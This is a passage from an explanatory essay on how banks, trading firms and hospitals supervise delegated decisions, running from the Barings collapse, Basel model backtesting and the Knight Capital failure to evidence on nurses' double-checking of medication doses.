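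In the model, the manager and the officer each work to find out which project is best. If the manager finds out, she chooses for herself. If only the officer does, she follows his recommendation, provided their interests are close enough that this is better for her than doing nothing. Suppose she learns enough to judge 30 per cent of cases and he learns enough to judge 80 per cent, independently of each other. He then effectively decides 56 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.8), although he has no formal right to decide any.

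A manager could gain control by investigating more, but the more often she overrules a subordinate, the less reason he has to investigate. This may partly explain what happened at the Indian branches that gained a more senior head. In this model, a manager can benefit from having too many files to read, because the workload in effect commits her to leaving her staff alone.

If a reviewer approves all 300 of a loan officer's proposals, the officer may have excellent judgement, or the reviewer may not be reading them. If she isn't reading them, he has been lending on his own. The loans are then fair evidence of how he decides alone, but the bank has already taken the risk that her review was supposed to prevent, without anyone deciding to give him that authority.

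## Trading losses and bank-built risk models, 1995 to 2026

Managers at Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, kept sending money to a trader in Singapore without checking what he needed it for. By the time they checked, in February 1995, he had lost more than the bank's capital. Less than a year later, bank supervisors agreed on a test for the statistical models that banks could use to calculate their required capital and, unlike Barings, wrote down in advance what would happen after bad results.

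### The trader who kept the books

Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore in 1992. He was allowed only to carry out clients' orders and to trade for the bank by "switching". This meant buying futures on the Nikkei 225, the Japanese share index, on the Singapore or Osaka exchange, whichever had the lower price, and selling the same amount on the other. If share prices fell, the gain on one exchange would roughly offset the loss on the other.

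Leeson also ran the back office, which records, confirms and settles trades, so he could make an unauthorised trade and decide how it appeared in the books. The Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), treated his control of both trading and the back office as one of the bank's central failures.

Leeson hid his losses in account 88888, which Barings Futures opened in July 1992 for trading errors. According to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the inquiry, he had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London. He then traded between this account and the switching accounts, and had the settlement staff change the prices afterwards.

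On 20 January 1995, for instance, account 88888 bought 6,984 Nikkei contracts from a switching account at 18,950, while the bank's records showed an average price of 19,019. Each contract was worth 500 yen per index point, so the 69-point difference moved about 240 million yen out of the hidden account and into the profits that London could see. Five such trades between 20 and 26 January moved a net 2,245 million yen.

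The inquiry's figures show how far the reported record was from the real one:

| Period | Reported profit (£ million) | Actual loss (£ million) | Total loss so far (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | 21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | 185 | 208 |
| January and February 1995 | 18.6 | 619 | 827 |

Leeson had also sold 70,892 options without authority, and Barings would profit from them only if the Nikkei stayed fairly steady. After the Kobe earthquake of 17 January the index fell, and he bought more and more futures. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) points out that Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses at the end of 1994, when its recorded capital was about £350 million. A quarter of the eventual losses came on a single day. Closing the remaining positions brought the total loss to £927 million.

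### Why his bosses trusted him more

Barings' managers in London thought Leeson was a star. At one point his supposed arbitrage produced more than 60 per cent of the revenue of the bank's worldwide derivatives business, and his bosses proposed a bonus of $720,000 for 1994. In Leeson's account, which appeared in The Independent's *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*, a senior manager became excited by the reported profits and took direct responsibility for him. Leeson also says his reporting lines were so hazy that he could run his own operation.

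Those profits should have made the bank suspicious. Rivals with more capital could have copied a simple, nearly riskless trade and soon made it less profitable. So either Leeson was taking risks that London did not know about, or his figures were wrong. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the inquiry considered the profits abnormal and thought they should have attracted close attention long before the collapse (Hansard, 1995). Managers mostly congratulated themselves, and did not know that most of the reported switching profit came from Japanese government bonds rather than shares.

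It was also unclear who should have asked. Barings had a matrix structure, in which Leeson answered to local managers in Singapore and to product managers elsewhere. His local managers believed that London supervised his trading, while managers in London and Tokyo each believed that the other did. As a result, nobody accepted responsibility for him throughout 1994.

### The audit of 1994

Barings' internal auditors visited Singapore in July 1994 and reported that Leeson's control of both the front and back offices was "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and approving the reconciliations with the exchange and with the bank accounts. The regional operations manager told them that Leeson would give up these duties immediately, but Leeson kept all four.

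The bank left Leeson in place because of his experience and his profits, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*. The auditors had also wanted an experienced risk manager in Singapore, but senior managers said there was not enough work for a full-time post. An early draft of the audit recommended comparing the money London sent with the money the exchange required. Leeson objected that this would be cumbersome, a senior manager agreed, and the recommendation was dropped.

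That comparison would probably have exposed him, because he could falsify his trading records but not the amount of cash leaving London. By the end of 1994 the London and Tokyo offices had sent Singapore $354 million, and in the next two months they sent another $835 million. He often asked for a round sum, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. Staff in London thought the split implausible and joked about it, but kept sending the money. On paper, Barings was lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million.

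The Singapore exchange wrote to Barings Futures on 11 January 1995 about a shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888. The regional operations manager let Leeson draft the reply.

A cap on the total size of Leeson's positions would have been another safeguard. Barings had not set one because, in theory, his purchases and sales cancelled out. But the Osaka exchange published his position there every week, so head office could have enforced a cap on that position without relying on what he told them.

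### Whose failure was it?

The inquiry put most of the blame on Leeson and on the absence of effective controls. Leeson declined to cooperate, and legal obstacles in Singapore kept some documents from the investigators, who could not determine his motives or rule out accomplices. Singapore's inspectors were harsher on management. They thought that if key people in London really had not known of account 88888, their ignorance strongly suggested gross negligence or wilful blindness.

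According to the University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, Mr Justice Parker later held in an English court that directors may trust the competence and integrity of those below them "to a reasonable extent", but still have a duty to supervise the work they delegate. He disqualified three Barings directors from running companies for four, five and six years. Leeson was sentenced in Singapore to six and a half years in prison.

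### Separating the duties, and checking that they are separate

The most direct remedy is to give trading and settlement to different people who report to different managers. A third group, independent of both, measures the risk, sets limits and checks the prices in the books. This group needs its own sources of information. At Barings, the risk reports in London showed almost no danger because they relied on the positions Leeson supplied.

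A bank can say it has separated duties without doing so. At the New York branch of the Japanese bank Daiwa, Toshihide Iguchi both traded American government bonds and controlled the records of the bonds the bank held. He covered losses by selling bonds without recording the sales. After American examiners criticised his dual role in 1993, a branch official falsely stated in writing that the bank had separated his duties. By the time Iguchi confessed in 1995, he had lost $1.1 billion over about 12 years.

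Even when the back office is truly separate from the traders, the separation can fail if the back office does little checking. National Australia Bank had five risk management committees, but in 2003 its currency traders noticed that the back office started reconciling trades at nine in the morning. According to The Treasurer (2004), they entered false trades at about eight and reversed them before nine. That October they realised that the back office had stopped checking option trades between the bank's own desks, which gave them another way to hide losses.

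Société Générale, a large French bank, also had a separate back office, but one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, still built up enormous unauthorised positions, which the bank discovered in January 2008. Kerviel had once worked in the departments that processed and checked trades. He entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset his real ones, then cancelled or replaced the fictitious trades before anyone had to confirm them. His trades set off dozens of internal alerts, but staff mostly accepted his explanations. A news story reposted under the title *Nick Leeson* gives the loss as 4.9 billion euros, far more than Leeson's. Société Générale survived because it was much bigger than Barings and could raise new capital.

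Barings let one man both make trades and settle them. Société Générale had separate staff to check trades, but they asked the trader to explain each alert when they could have asked the other party whether the trade existed.

### Two weeks away from the desk

A trader who hides losses has to keep replacing false trades and answering awkward telephone calls. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) advises banks to keep people in sensitive jobs away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, on the grounds that most frauds require "the continual presence of the wrongdoer".

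The Federal Reserve wants banks to bar an employee on holiday from doing their work electronically and to have a colleague process it each day. The absence should also last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. Otherwise, false entries could go undetected until the trader returns.

The end of Barings shows how quickly a search of Nick Leeson's records in his absence might have exposed his losses. Tony Railton, a settlements clerk from London, had found a gap of 14 billion yen by 17 February 1995, but Leeson kept postponing their meeting. On 23 February Leeson came, left almost at once and fled the country. Three colleagues then searched the records in his office and within about 90 minutes identified the cause as account 88888, which he had kept secret for more than two and a half years.

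### Value at risk

An honest trader can still take too much risk, so a bank also needs to measure the risk of the positions it knows about. By the mid-1990s many banks used value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a given time at a given level of confidence. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99 per cent is £10 million, its model predicts that the bank will lose more than £10 million on one trading day in 100. VaR does not show whether the loss on that day will be £11 million or £500 million.

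Supervisors require banks to hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee let banks with approved internal models base their capital for market risk on VaR over ten days. Each bank had to multiply its average VaR over the last 60 trading days by at least three. If the average was £30 million, the bank needed at least £90 million, or the previous day's VaR if that was higher.

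This gave banks a reason to choose a model that produced low VaR estimates. Supervisors responded with backtesting, which compares each day's forecast with what happened. A day on which the loss exceeds the one-day VaR is called an exception. A correct model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year.

### Green, yellow and red

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones, like a traffic light. The chance of exactly k exceptions follows from the binomial formula. If each day is independent and a correct model has a 1 per cent chance of an exception, then

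P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For no exceptions this is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1 per cent. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 per cent. Together these come to 89.2 per cent, so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8 per cent of the time through bad luck.

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a model whose VaR covers only 97 per cent of days, so exceptions happen three times as often as they should.

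| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance for a correct model | Chance for a model with 97 per cent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 22.1% |

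About one such faulty model in eight would stay green for the year. A model with 98 per cent coverage, which has twice the intended number of exceptions on average, would stay green 43.9 per cent of the time. Moving the boundary would not solve this, because if supervisors rated models yellow from three exceptions, they would catch more faulty models but also question 45.7 per cent of the correct ones.

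The Basel Committee therefore chose a moderate response to a yellow result. The multiplier should normally rise, but the bank can try to show that its model is sound. The increase should apply if an overseas office reported its positions wrongly, but the supervisor may decide against it if markets were unusually volatile and nearly every bank's model failed. In the red zone, the multiplier is meant to rise to four automatically, and the bank must start improving its model at once. If the problems are severe, the supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model.

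The multipliers also remove most of the reward for understating risk. If daily results follow a normal curve, a model with 97 per cent coverage produces a VaR about 19 per cent too low. Weighting each multiplier in the table by its probability gives an average of about 3.64 for that model and 3.05 for a correct one. The bank with the faulty model would hold capital of about 0.81 × 3.64, or 2.94, times the true VaR, compared with 3.05 for a bank with a correct model. It would save less than 4 per cent of its capital and face questions from its supervisor. The true saving could be larger, because real markets have more extreme days than a normal curve predicts and the penalty arrives late. Still, few promotion rules in banking, medicine or aviation specify the penalty for a bad record so exactly.

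The calculation assumes that exceptions are independent, which is the same weakness as in multiplying engine failure rates. When a crisis makes markets more volatile, a model based on the quiet months before the crisis can have ten exceptions in a few weeks, all with the same cause. The Basel Committee allowed supervisors to treat that case differently, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

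A bank's trading income can also distort the test. Fees may hide a trading loss, and trades made during the day can cause a loss that the model was not meant to predict, because it measures the risk of the positions held the evening before. The Basel Committee urged banks to run the test with both their actual results and the results they would have had if those positions had not changed. Both versions might have missed Leeson, who falsified his positions and profits.

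Supervisors later replaced VaR as the basis for capital with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, which unlike VaR reflects how large those losses are. They still tested banks' models by counting exceptions to VaR. The Basel Committee's *MAR99 Application guidance* (2019) carried the backtesting framework into the Committee's consolidated rules.

### Banks' own estimates of credit risk

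In 2004 the Basel II agreement extended the use of internal models from trading to ordinary lending, where most banks have far more money at risk. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. Banks with permission for the advanced version also estimate how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of it the bank would lose. Supervisors set the formula that converts these estimates into the capital the bank must hold. The approach resembles scoring individual loans, except that the bank's estimate now affects its own safety margin as well as the customer's application.

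Supervisors introduced it in stages. A bank first had to show that it had used a broadly similar rating system for at least three years. Prior use mattered because a bank that relies on its ratings to approve and price loans has a reason to make them accurate. The bank then ran the old and new calculations in parallel, a form of shadow running, before the new one took effect.

After that, floors required a bank using the simpler version to hold at least 95 per cent of the old capital requirement in the first year, 90 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. If the old rules required 100 million euros and the model gave 70 million, the bank would have to hold 95 million, then 90 million, then 80 million. The floors limited how far a badly wrong model could reduce a bank's capital while supervisors learned about the model.

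Credit models take much longer to check than trading models. A trading model makes 250 forecasts a year, each of which can be checked the next day. A credit model forecasts a year ahead, and one recession affects thousands of borrowers together. If a bank puts a group of firms' annual risk of default at 0.2 per cent, the rule of three means that 1,500 of them would have to get through the year without a default before the record alone supported that figure, even if defaults were independent. A bank could therefore underestimate its credit risk for years before its record clearly showed the error.

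### When the estimates save the bank money

German banks moved their loan portfolios one at a time from the standard rules to their own risk models, which offered a good way to study whether the banks were too optimistic. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the standard rules, including loans to the same firm.

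They found that the models systematically understated defaults. Loans under the new approach had lower estimated risk and needed less capital, yet more of them defaulted. Banks that stood to gain more from low estimates understated risk more. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk missing from the figures for the supervisor.

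An unintentional modelling error could explain low estimates, since the models drew on fairly calm years. It would not easily explain why the error was larger where banks gained more from it, or why interest rates moved in the opposite direction from the risk estimates. The prior-use requirement was supposed to prevent this by making banks rely on their own estimates, but apparently a bank could meet it and still price its loans on better information.

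### A lasting floor, and the banks' objection

The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with a permanent output floor of 72.5 per cent. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk) both with its own models and under the standard rules. The figure it uses to set its capital must be at least 72.5 per cent of the standard one. If the standard rules give 100 billion euros and the bank's models give 60 billion, the bank must use 72.5 billion. At a basic requirement of 8 per cent, its minimum capital rises from 4.8 billion to 5.8 billion euros.

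The floor works without supervisors having to prove that a model is wrong. It therefore limits the model's authority, whereas the traffic light changes that authority in response to the model's record.

Banks object that the standard rules don't reflect real differences in risk. The rules may treat loans to a company with almost no debt and loans to a struggling one alike if neither has a credit rating from an outside agency, although a competent lender can easily tell the two apart. If the floor determines the bank's capital, a loan to the strong company uses up as much capital as a loan to the weak one but earns less interest. This gives the bank a reason to prefer the weak company, the opposite of what supervisors want.

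This is a serious objection, and it was why supervisors first allowed internal models. It is strongest for a bank that has many unusually safe loans and good evidence that they are safe. But the German results show that a low estimate may reflect what the bank gains from it, and supervisors often cannot tell in time whether it does. A floor that stops a bank's modelled total from falling below 72.5 per cent of the standard figure is a reasonable compromise, though the evidence doesn't show that 72.5 is the right number.

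Countries have adopted the floor at different speeds. The European Union introduced it at 50 per cent in January 2025, rising to 55 per cent in 2026 and 72.5 per cent in 2030, with some reliefs lasting longer. The United Kingdom set a start date of 1 January 2027. American regulators proposed in 2023 to stop large banks using their own models for credit risk, but the banks fiercely opposed the plan and the regulators did not adopt it in that form. Large American banks already faced a different floor. Under a 2010 law, their models cannot reduce required capital below the amount set by the generally applicable rules.

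### Who may change the model?

Supervisors' tests depend on the bank continuing to use the model they approved, or at least on someone examining each change. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk. It covers any model a bank relies on, including those for pricing and lending. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval, and have enough influence to get it changed. These reviewers should examine the model's logic and data before the bank uses it, then monitor it and compare its forecasts with results.

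The Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. In January 2012 these positions pushed the bank over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. At the end of the month the bank approved a new VaR model, which cut the office's reported risk by about half. This ended the breach and let the traders keep adding to their positions.

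The model was partly a set of spreadsheets into which someone copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look calmer than it was. The office whose risk the model measured had developed it and pressed the reviewers to finish quickly. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May, and the bank eventually lost about $6 billion on the positions.

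The faulty formula did not cause the trades, and the bank might have lost heavily even with a correct one. But when the old model produced a warning, the bank replaced the model instead of reducing the positions. A safer rule would have kept the old limit in force until the two models had run side by side for some months and someone outside the office had explained why they disagreed. Supervisors had required similar parallel runs for credit models years earlier.

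SR 11-7 was still on the Federal Reserve's (2014) list of guidance when officials updated the list in July 2024. According to a later headline on the Risk.net page for *Leeson offers op risk insight*, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, wants the guidance repealed, but the banks' own heads of model risk want to keep it.

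## Trading algorithms and the second human check, 2010 to 2026

JPMorgan's traders built their positions over months, which left time for someone to question the new risk model. A trading algorithm can build positions worth billions of dollars before anyone can intervene. Since 2010, American and European regulators have therefore required firms to put automatic limits between their algorithms and the market. A second person still checks many slower decisions, such as large payments and doses of medicine, and researchers in hospitals have measured how much difference the second check makes.

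### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated Knight's failure of 1 August 2012. According to its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure came from software that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

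Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did the same job and counted the shares traded, so that it would stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would keep trading indefinitely if anything switched it on.

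In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. From 27 July technicians installed the code on a few servers at a time, but one of them failed to install it on the last of the eight. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

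On the morning of 1 August, events went as follows:

- From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and went on trading after customers' orders were complete.
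- Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
- Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

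Knight had installed the code in stages, but this gave it little protection because it had no checkpoint between one group of servers and the next. The first servers also could not build a track record, because the orders that would use the new code did not arrive until 1 August. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. A second person could easily have done this, with eight servers to compare and several days available.

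The account that filled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. Like the cap on Tommaso Portinari's lending in Bruges, it could work only if somebody noticed the breach and acted. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

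### Limits that act before anyone looks

The SEC adopted its market-access rule in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because of a drafting error he did not notice. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

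A person could not have approved Knight's orders one at a time. At ten seconds each, someone working eight hours a day would need almost 1,400 days to approve 4 million orders. A computer can compare each order with a limit almost instantly. People at the firm still decide how much risk is acceptable, but they do so once, when they set the limit. This works only for risks that can be expressed as a number. A limit can stop an order that is far too large, but not an order of normal size for shares that are a bad investment.

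The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers the whole life of a trading algorithm:

| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before use | Test the algorithm away from the live market, and have a person chosen by senior management authorise it |
| First use | Set limits on the number of securities and trading venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions |
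| Every order | Automatically block orders whose price, value or volume is out of range |
| Repeated trades | Switch a strategy off after a set number of executions, until a designated person switches it on again |
| During trading | Have both the trader and an independent risk team watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Emergency | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once |
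| Every year | Validate the algorithms and controls, and test them at twice the highest volume of the past six months |

The rule on repeated trades would have suited Knight's case well, since Power Peg went on filling orders that were already full.

The emergency power is known as a kill switch. To use it selectively, a firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, and the regulation requires firms to track this. But the switch cancels only unexecuted orders. Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so more than 7,000 would have gone through in the five seconds the regulation allows for an alert. Somebody must also be willing to use the switch, and the SEC found that Knight's technicians lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

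The limits for first use resemble the bottom step of a lending ladder. The regulation calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring of a newly introduced algorithm, but it doesn't specify what results would justify wider limits. When setting their overall risk limits, firms must consider how long they have used trading algorithms, among other factors.

### 711 warnings in one box

Even a firm with many automatic limits may lack the one it needs. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes an error at Citigroup's London broker on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, and created a basket of orders worth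 $444 billion.

The trader did check the total. But a price feed was down, so the system used a price of minus one, and the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of these were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which can be overridden, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft block concerned the basket's total value, but because of the missing price it displayed only a message that the system could not find the value. A final box showed the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

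The automatic controls stopped most of the order. Hard blocks removed $248 billion, and later controls rejected or suspended most of the rest. The algorithm also released the orders in small slices to spread them over the day. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader noticed a strange position in a separate risk system and cancelled what was left, about 14 minutes after placing the order. The bank lost $48 million. An index of European shares had meanwhile fallen about 4 per cent below its previous close.

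A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk did not. Citigroup had also loosened another control in March 2020, when the pandemic made share prices volatile. It raised the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 5 per cent to 15. Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, so the extra authority granted in an emergency stayed in place.

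The people monitoring the trading did worse than the software. One monitoring team was on leave. The team covering for it received 284 alerts about the orders and did not escalate them, although its members were phoning other desks and reading the newswires to find out why the market had dropped. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that orders had been suspended. The team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

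The same person made the mistake and dismissed the warnings, so the soft blocks were not a second check. Two years earlier, Citigroup had assigned three people to one payment, and that also failed.

### Three approvals of one mistake

In August 2020 Citigroup, which was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Because of a quirk in the bank's software, staff had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account. To divert it, they had to tick three boxes, but they ticked only one.

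The trial court's 2021 ruling describes how this error passed the bank's checks. One contractor entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a senior manager at the bank approved it. All three believed that ticking one box was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. Citigroup sent the lenders about $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money.

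Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and the trial judge let them keep it. An appeals court overturned that decision in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). According to *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), the judges thought the circumstances were odd enough to put the lenders on notice of a mistake, because Revlon's debt was not yet due.

More care from the two reviewers might not have helped, because they checked the entry against the same mistaken idea of a correct entry that the first contractor had. The failure resembles one mechanic making the same mistake on both engines. A reviewer who compared the amount about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million that was due could have caught the error without understanding the boxes.

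Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, report that in April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account in Brazil with $81 trillion instead of payments totalling $280. The payments had become stuck after a sanctions check, and the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The employee did not delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field, and a second official approved the entry.

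A third employee noticed that the bank's balances looked wrong and caught the error 90 minutes after it reached the accounts. The mistake was enormous in the balances, but the other two employees had been looking at different evidence, so the third may have been no more careful than they were. A similar check on cash would probably have exposed Nick Leeson at Barings.

No money left Citigroup. The bank maintains that it could not have made a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped the funds (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). That is plausible, as the sum was more than 500 times the bank's market value. A simple automatic cap on the entry screen could also have rejected a figure that large before either person saw it. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. Banks do not have to report near misses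 to regulators, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a second check works.

### What a second nurse adds

Hospitals offer better data because nurses give thousands of doses under similar conditions, and an observer can compare each one with the patient's records. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first one gives it, particularly if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child.

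*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking, only three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no clear link, and one measured only how often staff carried out the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The largest trial, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses and found 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with a double-check and 3.0 without. But it relied on patients' charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors.

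Westbrook and colleagues went on to watch nurses at work. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses, and a reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked looked for errors. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always complied, at least on paper:

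| Kind of check, where the hospital required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed by the first nurse | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second something that may influence the second nurse's answer. Suppose a child needs 150 milligrams of a drug that comes as 50 milligrams per millilitre. The first nurse draws up 5 millilitres by mistake and asks, "That's 5, isn't it?" The second nurse sees 5 on the syringe and agrees. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose herself before she hears the first nurse's answer. She gets 3 millilitres, and they have to find out why they disagree.

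In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of every 1,000 doses are wrong when they reach the second nurse, and she misses one error in ten when she does her own calculation. If she always calculates, five errors get through. If she calculates only one time in five and otherwise accepts the first nurse's answer, 41 get through. The hospital would record 1,000 completed double-checks in both cases.

Westbrook and colleagues found no clear benefit from double-checking where the hospital required it. The odds ratio for an error was 0.89, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the checks might have prevented a fair number of errors or none. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

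*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* describes a randomised test with 640 opportunities to detect an error. Nurses working alone caught 66.3 per cent of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7 per cent. The improvement was limited to experienced nurses.

This is good evidence that an independent check helps, but it helps less than it would if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. In that case, with each nurse missing 33.7 per cent of errors, both would miss about 11 per cent (0.337 × 0.337) and the pair would catch 89 per cent. The pair's lower actual catch rate suggests that nurses tend to miss the same errors even when neither influences the other, much like the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

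Staff may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared an opioid, the median participant completed one of the seven items in the double-check, and fewer than half of participants checked the dose.

### When extra guards make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. The first of his three reasons is that any guard may be the thief. If each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal, a site with five guards has about a 0.5 per cent chance of employing at least one traitor, and a site with 50 has almost a 5 per cent chance. Whether this matters depends on what one guard can do alone. Under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, a single traitor needs an accomplice, but if every guard carries a key to the vault, a traitor can act alone and each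 new guard increases the risk of theft.

Sagan's second reason is that people try less hard when they share a task. Suppose a bank's only reviewer catches 90 of every 100 errors, so ten get through. The bank then adds a second reviewer, and because each relies on the other, each catches only 60 per cent. Even if their misses are independent, 16 errors now get through (0.4 × 0.4 × 100), six more than with one reviewer.

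His third reason is that people who feel protected take more risks. A manager may approve larger payments because three people check each one, or a trader may stop reading soft warnings, believing that a hard block will catch anything serious. These risks can offset the added safety without managers noticing, because the number of checks on paper has gone up.

Sagan's argument shows that extra checks can backfire, but not that they usually do. Defenders of second checks reply that a check remains useful if it is independent and reviewers do not have too many to do. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices takes roughly this view in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It accepts that Koyama and colleagues exposed a lack of good studies, but still recommends independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously.

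The randomised test supports the part about independence. The reasoning about volume is strong. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer will approve 999 correct ones for every error and may well stop looking closely. People who review the work of AI agents face the same danger. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of earlier research, lists heavy workloads, interruptions and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip double-checks.

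Direct evidence that checks work better when there are fewer of them is mixed. Westbrook and colleagues also observed 1,577 doses for which a double-check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, from Westbrook's research centre, reports 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses, compared with 37 per 100 doses that were not double-checked. Nurses may have paid more attention to checks they had chosen to make. But more careful nurses may also have been more likely to ask for a check, in which case some of the difference would be due to their care rather than the check.

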